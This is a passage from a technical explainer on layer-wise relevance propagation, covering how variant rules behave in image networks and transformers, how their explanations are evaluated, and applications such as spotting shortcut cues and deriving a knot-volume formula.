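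The optimisation matters more in a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the amounts on the connections instead of the fractions. In the example network, the positive terms bring 2 into h1 and 4 into h2, but the terms leaving them are 3 and 4. These amounts do not conserve flow at h1, so the rule has to adjust them. With one hidden layer, it makes the flow through each hidden neuron proportional to the geometric mean of the amounts entering and leaving it, which is √6 for h1 and √16 for h2. After scaling to a total of 7, 2.66 passes through h1 and 4.34 through h2, and the inputs receive 4.83 and 2.17. Like Garson's algorithm, the new rule is sensitive to rescalings of a neuron's weights that leave the network's function unchanged.

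Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, using one rule throughout the network each time. They scored faithfulness by blurring patches in order of their relevance, and a higher score is better. The class correlation compares how the absolute relevance scores rank the pixels for the network's top two predicted classes.

| Rule | Faithfulness | Share of output left to biases | Class correlation |
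|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.053 | 92% | 0.76 |
| Positive-only | 0.431 | 16% | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 (corrected) | 0.431 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 9% | 1.00 |
| Random scores | −0.001 | – | – |

The basic rule did little better than random scores, because its positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. Sinkhorn propagation was less faithful than the positive-only rule and took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds. But every rule that beat the basic rule ranked the pixels almost identically for two different classes.

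### Why maps for different classes converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this similarity to the matrices of fractions. Under the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix that has no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. Suppose two upper neurons pass relevance to two lower ones. The first sends 0.7 of its relevance to one lower neuron and 0.3 to the other, and the second sends 0.4 and 0.6. The columns are then (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and their first entries differ by 0.3.

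If the layer below uses the same matrix, each column of the product is a weighted average of the original columns. The new columns are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), with a gap of 0.09. After five identical layers, the columns are about (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), with a gap of 0.002. Relevance is then distributed in almost the same way whichever upper neuron it starts from.

A rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column, turns any relevance at the top into the same pattern at the bottom, multiplied by some number. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes this number, so choosing a different class has no visible effect.

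Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolution slows the convergence because each neuron sends relevance only to its own patch, so how close the product comes to rank one in a real network must be measured.

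Convergence was measured by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passing both down and comparing the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The test covered VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, with 200 images. Under the positive-only rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. Larger values of α and β could prevent convergence, but the maps became noisy. The basic rule and DeepLIFT, which both allow positive and negative relevance to mix, did not converge.

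Despite this problem, a map can highlight the right object. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, repeating the design of an earlier study in which positive-only relevance fell on the objects the questions were about. The map did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, but it did when they changed the question. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question can affect the activations that the rule uses.

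Sixt and colleagues suggest that standard image datasets helped hide the problem, because most of their pictures show a single object. They also accept that it may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features can be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

### Replies to the objection

A related objection rests on randomisation tests, which replace a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and check whether the maps change. Many modified rules give similar maps even after several layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the weights but dispute using this test to rank methods.

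They prove that pure noise, unrelated from pixel to pixel, gets nearly the best possible result on the similarity measure, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A method can therefore do well on the test because its maps are noisy, the same flaw that the basic rule has.

They also argue that a good explanation should keep some of its structure when weights are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers' output, it remains irrelevant whatever the weights of the upper layers. Features with large activations are likely to contribute most even through random weights. If two groups have the same number of neurons but activations in one are at least ten times those in the other, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is about 3% or less by their formula. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around each block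 of layers, and randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals.

These are good reasons to use the test only to detect whether the weights have any effect, as Binder and colleagues recommend. They are a weaker reply to the comparison of classes, which leaves the network intact and changes only the output being explained. Some similarity between the explanations for the top two classes is reasonable, since both may be breeds of dog that share most of their features. But the basic rule gives a correlation of 0.76 on the same photographs, which suggests that shared features alone do not explain a correlation of 1.00.

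Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, rescales each to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive differences. This removes what the classes have in common. Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying convergence remains. In the five-layer example, subtracting one column from the other leaves 0.002 and −0.002, so the contrast depends on a small difference between two nearly identical patterns.

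Keeping negative terms is a more fundamental remedy, because a column with negative entries is no longer an average and need not lie between the columns above it. But including them is not enough by itself. With α = 2 and β = 1, a fifth of the relevance in Gibaru and Nyiri's maps was negative, and the class correlation was still 1.00.

Composites keep the signed terms in the top layers, where they matter most for the class. With LRP-Composite, VGG-16's maps change with the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change is coarse, because the fully connected layers can only strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map. Within each area, the convolutional layers still produce nearly the same detail. In ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem even at this coarse level, because the network averages over all positions just before its single fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues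 used alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers of their composites. A gamma composite with small γ near the top keeps more of the negative terms, and the rank-one theorem does not apply to it.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from modified rules show the input information the network uses in making its decision, not how important each input is. A map that stays the same for two classes could then still be informative about what the network picks up from the image, but it would no longer divide one particular output among the inputs, which is what LRP was designed to do.

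## Attention, normalisation and gating in transformers

The rules so far divide relevance among activations that a neuron multiplies by fixed weights and adds up. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another and divide vectors by their own size. The basic rule covers neither operation, and applying it anyway can double or cancel the relevance.

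### Where the basic rule fails

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The basic rule already covers these additions, since it can divide relevance among the terms of any sum.

Attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares the current token's query with every key, which gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights:

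o = Σᵢ Aᵢ · vᵢ

Both the attention weight Aᵢ and the value vᵢ depend on the input. If the basic rule treats one as a fixed weight, the other receives all the relevance of their product. Some early versions of LRP for transformers applied the rule both ways at once. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this passes on twice the relevance that arrived.

Gated layers, which the Llama language models use, have the same problem. Such a layer computes two vectors from the same input, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the two number by number. If two factors are 3 and 4, each would receive the full relevance of their product, 12.

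Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a vector at a steady size. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, while LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4). If the output is 10 times the first of these numbers plus 5 times the second, it equals 9. Gradient times input gives 1.82 for the 1 and −1.82 for the 7. These sum to 0 instead of 9 because scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the output unchanged, so the layers below receive no net relevance.

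### Holding attention constant

In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the values rather than the attention weights. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

A head with two tokens is enough to show the effect. Each token's vector is a single number, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and each value is 4 times that number. The second token is the current one, so the query is x2. Each key is 1.0986 times the token's number, which gives scores of 2.20 and 1.10. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 · 8 + 0.25 · 4 = 7.

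| Path | Input value | Weights along it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → value 1 → output | 2 | 4, 0.75 | 6 |
| x2 → value 2 → output | 1 | 4, 0.25 | 1 |

When the attention weights are used as edge weights, each input's relevance is again a sum of path products, and the relevances add up to the output. The attention weights have the same role as the mask in a ReLU network, which also depends on the input but stays fixed during the backward pass. Ordinary gradient times input gives 7.65 and 1. Its total is too high because raising x1 also increases the attention weight on the first token, and the gradient includes this effect.

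CP-LRP does not explain why the first token got a weight of 0.75. Equal weights would have given an output of 6, so the extra weight on the first token adds 1 to the output. The query and the keys produced this extra weight, but CP-LRP assigns them no relevance. A neuron that affects a head only by changing its attention weights will therefore score zero for that head, however much the prediction depends on it.

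The scores also differ from the effect of hiding a token. If a mask hides the first token, all the attention moves to the second and the output falls from 7 to 4. If the mask hides the second token's key and value but leaves its query in place, the output rises to 8.

### Repairs for normalisation, activations and gates

Ali and colleagues treat normalisation in the same way, by holding the divisor constant. In the example, dividing the vector (1, 7) by a fixed 5 gives relevances of 2 and 7, which restores the total of 9. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector. But the rule leaves out each number's effect on the divisor. Raising the 7 slightly would lower the output, because it would shrink the other number's share, yet the 7 still receives most of the positive relevance.

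Transformers usually replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. The identity rule passes all the relevance of the function's output to its input, as the basic rule already does, so the factor in the path product is still f(z)/z. For SiLU at z = −2, this ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the two have opposite signs. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a method for approximating activation patching, implements the rule by writing the function as z times a number between 0 and 1 and holding that number constant.

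For gates, the half rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance. If the factors are 3 and 4 and the product's relevance is 12, each receives 6. An alternative is to hold the gate constant, as with attention, and give all the relevance to the other factor. The reason for dividing relevance equally is that the product is zero if either factor is zero. The two factors are therefore equally necessary, and their Shapley values against a baseline of zero are equal. Achtibat and colleagues prove the general case, in which each of N factors receives 1/N of the relevance.

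### Passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP applies the half rule to attention as well. The values receive half of the relevance and the attention weights receive the other half, which then has to pass through the softmax to the scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i and Rᴬᵢ is the relevance of its attention weight, the rule is

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (Rᴬᵢ − Aᵢ · Σₖ Rᴬₖ)

This is gradient times input for the softmax alone. The half rule then divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

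In the two-token example, the attention weights receive relevances of 3 and 0.5, and so do the values. The softmax rule assigns 0.82 and −0.41 to the attention scores. The first key gets 0.41, the second key gets −0.21, and the second token's query gets 0.21. The second token's key and query cancel, so the totals for the two tokens are 3.41 and 0.5.

| Method | First token | Second token | Total |
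|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.65 | 1 | 8.65 |
| CP-LRP (attention constant) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| AttnLRP | 3.41 | 0.5 | 3.91 |
| Fall in output when masked | 3 | −1 | – |

AttnLRP does not conserve relevance at the softmax, where it loses 3.09 of the output. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this loss to a hidden bias, because a softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all of them are zero. Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either by spreading the bias's share over the scores or by applying the identity rule. Both approaches can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next propagation step then divides by that zero. On a question about Mount Everest given to Llama 2, these methods produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

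The main argument for propagating relevance through the softmax is that queries and keys affect the output. AttnLRP can score neurons inside them, which CP-LRP cannot. In the Everest example, the model had to state how high an expedition climbed in 1922. AttnLRP gave the highest score to the correct number in the passage, while CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the start-of-text token and also highlighted irrelevant words.

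However, when one attention weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely affect it, so the rule passes almost no relevance to the query and keys. AttnLRP therefore explains why a head attends to a particular token least well when the head attends almost entirely to that token. Achtibat and colleagues note that relevance still reaches the input through the values.

### Modified gradients and elementary operations

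Like the basic rule, all of these rules can run as ordinary backpropagation with parts of the forward pass held constant. For the half rule, the program writes a product ab as ½ab + ½ab and treats the second term as a constant. This halves the gradient without changing the output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that this approach is equivalent to the explicit rules and reports that it ran AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form for forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many inputs.

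New model designs still tend to need new code, because most LRP software assigns rules to whole layers. Lee and Millan Arias instead assign rules to elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products. With rules for 47 types of operation, their program DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Whisper, a speech recogniser, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Coverage means only that an operation has a rule. They tested the quality of the scores on four models.

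On two question-answering models, the highest-scoring token was inside the model's own answer 97.5% and 98.6% of the time. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a test that blurs image patches in order of relevance. This tie mainly confirms that the software works, because Lee and Millan Arias had set DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP's recommended settings for images, which skip the softmax. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory against 0.96 GB.

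### Relevance for positions

Attention alone does not register token order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, or ALiBi, which adjusts each attention score according to the distance between the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to this positional information.

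One set of propagation rules divides the relevance of a sum of content and position between the two terms in proportion to their values. For rotary encoding, these rules give the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, positions received between 9% and 22% of the relevance.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a case where the existing rules fail completely. A head's query, key and value weights are all zero, so its output depends only on ALiBi's distance term and a bias. AttnLRP scores both tokens as zero. This is a fair score for the tokens' content, since changing it would not change the output. But the explanation is incomplete, because position determines the output and AttnLRP has no way to assign relevance to position.

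Combining AttnLRP with position scores brings modest gains. Bakish and colleagues tested how well each method ranks the words of film reviews, using a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On their generation test, where higher is better, AttnLRP scored 0.779, position scores alone 0.771 and the combination 0.796. On multiple-choice questions put to Llama 3, position scores alone (0.374) did slightly better than AttnLRP (0.365), and the combination reached 0.377.

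How the scores are combined seems to matter as much as including positions at all. Bakish and colleagues keep a separate positional score for each layer and add up only the positive ones. Without this step, the combination scored 0.759 on the film reviews, lower than AttnLRP. But with the negative scores dropped, the final scores no longer add up to the output, and this failure of conservation was one of the original complaints.

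### Comparisons on language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing tokens with zeros, once in order of decreasing relevance and once in order of increasing relevance, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. For question answering, they instead checked how often the highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer. That is a weaker test, since a model may rely on words outside the answer. The table starts with CP-LRP, which holds attention, gates and routing constant, and switches to AttnLRP's rules one part at a time. (Routing is a softmax that chooses between alternative sublayers in Mixtral.)

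| Rules | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Also in routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

AttnLRP's rules helped at every step, but on Mixtral more than half of the improvement came from the rules for gates and routing. For Llama 2 on film reviews, the rules for gates alone accounted for about half. Comparing the full methods therefore overstates the benefit of passing relevance through attention.

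In a vision transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image models when speed is a priority.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* evaluated explanation methods with a grammar test instead of a removal test. Its 29,000 test cases come from natural sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each method explains the difference between the two verbs' logits, and the token it should identify is the verb's subject. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

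| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | – | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

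ALTI-Logit also holds attention and normalisation constant, but it does not trace the outputs of the layers between attention blocks back to their inputs. It did best on GPT-2, where CP-LRP also beat AttnLRP, while AttnLRP was clearly ahead on Llama. The study does not explain this difference between model families. Llama's gated layers may be part of the reason, but AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gates.

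The signs of the scores were much less informative than their ranking. Another measure counted the subject token as correct if its relevance was positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance was zero or negative. All three decomposition methods did worse than random scores on this measure, so a positive score is not good evidence that a token is the subject.

### When the same function is written differently

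*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different explanations of the same function. Its example is the product of three inputs, 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, which a program can compute by multiplying either the first two numbers first or the last two first.

| How the program multiplies | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
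|---|---|---|---|
| (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first version, the last multiplication assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of the other two numbers, which then receive 6 each. In the second version, the 2 receives 12 and the 4 receives 6. The function and its gradients are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the multiplications. This violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation.

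The proof applies to the half rule when it is applied to one multiplication at a time. If the program treated all three factors as a single product, the general rule proved by Achtibat et al. would give each factor 8. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, merging larger parts of the attention block before propagating relevance, but they did not develop or test it. Merging operations conflicts with the approach of DynamicLRP, whose rules apply to the smallest operations in the program.

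You and colleagues then built two small networks with attention but no softmax. One multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first, which gives the same output when there is no softmax. The networks shared their weights and classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The scores' correlation with the effects of removing single pixels was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

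Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as its definition guarantees, but the correlation of those scores with pixel removal was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not guarantee faithfulness. The experiment shows that the product rule depends on how the program is written. It does not show that AttnLRP's scores for a normal language model are unstable, because standard transformers have a softmax between the two products, which rules out this particular rearrangement.

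### Agreement with leaving out one token

You et al. also measured leave-one-out scores in a standard transformer. They masked each token in turn and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, using versions of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of short sentences (the SST dataset) and film reviews (IMDB). The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the leave-one-out scores. It also gives a deletion score, which is the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. Higher values are better for both measures.

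| Method | SST correlation | SST deletion | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the values. On the short sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, which You and colleagues attribute to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule uses a linear approximation that holds only for small changes in the scores, but leave-one-out removes a whole token, which is a large change. When all the scores are equal, they carry no information about the tokens, but the softmax still produces attention weights that can receive relevance.

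To find where the error arises, You and colleagues held attention constant in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On the short sentences, doing this in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the result for all 12, while doing it in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers are the main source of error. The results on film reviews support this less clearly. Holding attention constant in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, about 0.30, came from holding it constant in the first seven to nine layers.

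Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On the film reviews, its deletion score was less than half that of either LRP method. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing one word changes the model's output little even if the model uses that word, and the effect appears only when many such words are removed. A method that assigns high relevance to all of them could therefore agree poorly with leave-one-out and still score well on deletion.

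The deletion scores do not show whether it is better to propagate relevance through the softmax. AttnLRP scored slightly better on the short sentences, and CP-LRP scored slightly better on the film reviews. However, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's attention rules worked better on film reviews from the same dataset. They used Llama 2 and replaced tokens with zeros, while You and colleagues used BERT and masked the tokens. As the two-token example shows, masking a token also redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens, which CP-LRP leaves out and AttnLRP captures only approximately.

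## Explaining a single prediction

People mostly use LRP to examine one prediction at a time, such as the label a model gave to a photograph or the next word it predicted. The backward pass produces a score for every input value. For one photograph in VGG-16, that is 150,528 scores, which a person can only make sense of when they are displayed as a picture.

### Heatmaps and marked text

A heatmap colours each pixel by its relevance, typically red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. A colour photograph has three input values per pixel, so the program first adds up their scores. The sum can be positive or negative, which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, count as an advantage over sensitivity analysis, which combines the three derivatives into a magnitude and loses their signs. Software usually then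 divides all the scores by the largest one. The strongest colour therefore appears in every map, whether the explained output was large or small, so colours can be compared only within a map.

For text, relevance scores can be shown by shading each word. Arras, Horn and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup messages by topic (*What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, 2016). The network represents each word as a vector, and adding up the scores of the vector's entries gives the word's relevance. LRP identified relevant words better than sensitivity analysis did. Arras and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier based on word counts. It was about as accurate as the network, but the network did better on a measure they devised of how well word scores capture a document's meaning.

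The network's design affects which words receive relevance. Each of its feature detectors scans the whole text, and the network keeps only the detector's highest value. LRP passes all of the detector's relevance to the place where that value occurred. If a message makes the same point twice, the weaker mention may therefore receive no relevance, even though it could supply the highest value if the stronger one were deleted.

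### What the signs mean

Bach and colleagues illustrated positive and negative relevance with handwritten digits, for which people can easily judge the evidence for and against a label. They coded ink as 1 and blank paper as −1, because an input of zero would receive no relevance under the basic rule. In images of a 3, the middle stroke had positive relevance for both "3" and "8". The blank area on the left, where an 8 has strokes, counted for "3" and against "8". The open top of a 4 counted for "4" and against "9".

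They then checked the scores by flipping pixels from ink to blank or from blank to ink. Flipping the pixels with the highest scores for "3" quickly lowered the network's prediction of "3" and turned the digit into an 8. Flipping pixels with scores near zero had much less effect. To test the negative scores, they computed scores for the output "8" on images of a 3 and flipped the pixels with the most negative scores. After enough flips, the network classified the images as eights. The same procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction of "9" rose only moderately.

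The blank pixels are also a reason not to judge a heatmap by how neatly it outlines the object. A heatmap that highlighted only the ink would miss some of the evidence the network uses to tell a 3 from an 8.

### One logit or the difference between two

A relevance map for "3" highlights the middle stroke, although that stroke doesn't help distinguish a 3 from an 8. To find out why a model scored one answer above another, we can explain the difference between their logits.

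Suppose the example network has a second output, h1 + h2, for a rival class. On the usual input, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the original output y is 7 and the rival's logit is 5. The difference, 2·h1 + 5·h3, is 2.

| Explained quantity | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Rival | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| y minus rival | 4 | −2 | 2 |

With the basic rule, a neuron's score for the difference between two outputs is its score for one output minus its score for the other. h2 contributes 4 to each output, so its score for the difference is 0. A logit difference also determines the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, whereas a single logit does not determine any probability. A difference of 2 makes y's class e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the rival.

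Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used logit differences to study language models' mistakes on four standard benchmarks. For each failed answer, they found the first wrong token and looked for an alternative that would have led towards a correct answer. They then applied AttnLRP to the logit of the wrong token minus that of the alternative, so words with positive scores pushed the model towards its mistake.

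In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where the alternative was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but it had no negative relevance in this model. Its relevance was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant words.

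The maps were informative in most cases from three benchmarks, which test instruction following, coding and multi-step tool use. Outside the tool-use benchmark, the input map did not help explain the mistake in 23 of 57 cases. Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the mistakes in mathematics, even after tracing the relevance through the model's layers. One model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. An input map can highlight the numbers in the problem, but it cannot show where the multiplication went wrong.

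These results cover only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark. The others were often excluded because Tan and colleagues could not find a single token that would have corrected the answer. Whether a map was informative was also a matter of judgement. Two annotators at first agreed on between 47% and 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88% of the coding cases after discussing the categories.

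A removal test on 60 failures gives firmer evidence. When the highest-scoring input tokens were masked one after another, the model stopped predicting the wrong token after an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. But this is easier than giving the right answer, and without a figure for randomly chosen tokens it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to good scores. The choice of alternative seems to matter less. When Tan and colleagues tried other plausible alternatives in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same.

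### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Correct predictions can need explaining too. Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to a classifier for Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The classifier was a model based on counts of local visual patterns, not a neural network. In pictures of aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for "aeroplane", while the plane's tail consistently counted against it. In pictures of cats, the classifier responded to fur texture, and also to wood and plaster that resembled it. Bach and colleagues based these readings on a few examples, though participants in the Pascal VOC workshops had already suspected that sky played a role.

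Blue sky is a useful cue for planes as long as they appear against the sky. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a cue with no connection to the object. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the Pascal VOC collection had a source tag, a line of text in the corner that credited the photographer. One classifier's heatmaps for these photographs placed much of the relevance on the tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of the car.

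Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because the tag was just as useful there. The heatmap highlighted the tag, and editing the photographs confirmed that it was responsible. The sky in the aeroplane pictures was not tested this way, so the evidence for its role is weaker.

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had actually learned to read the faces of the people asking the questions, and that he failed when he could not see them. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on unintended cues.

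### From relevance scores to a formula

If the same inputs receive high relevance across many predictions, the scores can also help simplify a model. Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020) did this in knot theory in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however it is drawn. Two of these are the Jones polynomial, which is an algebraic expression, and, for most knots, the hyperbolic volume, which measures the space around the knot. An earlier neural network had predicted the volume from the polynomial with an error of about 2.5%, but its weights did not show how the two were related.

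Craven and colleagues worked towards a formula in four steps:

1. They evaluated the polynomial at sets of points on the unit circle in the complex plane and trained a network on each of 18 sets. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons.
2. They used LRP to find the evaluations that mattered. Often the same few had high relevance for many different knots.
3. They retrained each network on those evaluations alone. The error never rose by more than 0.9 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.
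4. They found that the absolute value of a single evaluation was enough, plotted it against the volume, saw a logarithmic curve and fitted one.

With J for the Jones polynomial, the result is

V ≈ 6.20 · log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94

This formula has an average error of 2.86% on 1.7 million knots. Always guessing the average volume gives an error of 12%, and a formula of the same form at the point −1, which an earlier mathematician had used, gives 6.2%.

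LRP narrowed down the inputs, and people recognised the curve. Once Craven and colleagues knew the form of the formula, they tried it at points all along the upper half of the circle. The best point had an error of 2.83% and an angle of 2.3, close to the angle of 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 in the formula above, so the selection was a good one. The problem was unusually favourable, since even a network with five neurons per hidden layer could predict the volume to within about 4%. Most networks probably have no such short formula.

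### Steering a model by its relevance scores

Relevance can also guide changes to a model's answer while the model is producing it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images or sounds. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there, and one suspected cause is that they rely too much on the text and too little on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens received only about 10% of the relevance.

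LIME (which shares its name with an older attribution method) adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers before the model produces each token. A few steps of gradient descent raise the relevance of the image tokens, while a penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original. The program discards the adjustments after each token, and the model's weights never change.

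On POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. In a second test, the models wrote captions for photographs.

| Model | Sentences with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 75.2% |
| with LIME | 42.7% | 72% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46% | 64.3% |
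| with LIME | 44.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6% | 55.1% |
| with LIME | 21.2% | 56.5% |

LLaVA's captions also included fewer of the objects that were in the picture, so some of its improvement may come from more cautious captions. The other two models' captions included fewer invented objects and more real ones.

The image's share of LLaVA's relevance rose from 10% to 17%, but the method optimises this share, so the rise is not independent evidence that the model uses the image better. The part of the image's relevance that fell within the object in question also rose, from 27% to 35%. This is stronger evidence, because the method had no information about where the object was. The method slows generation, because every new token requires several rounds of optimisation through the relevance calculation.

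### Removing inputs to check the scores

Flipping pixels, removing the source tag and masking tokens all test an explanation by changing the input. In the example network, the results of this test are consistent with the relevance assigned to one input but contradict the relevance assigned to the other.

| Change | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
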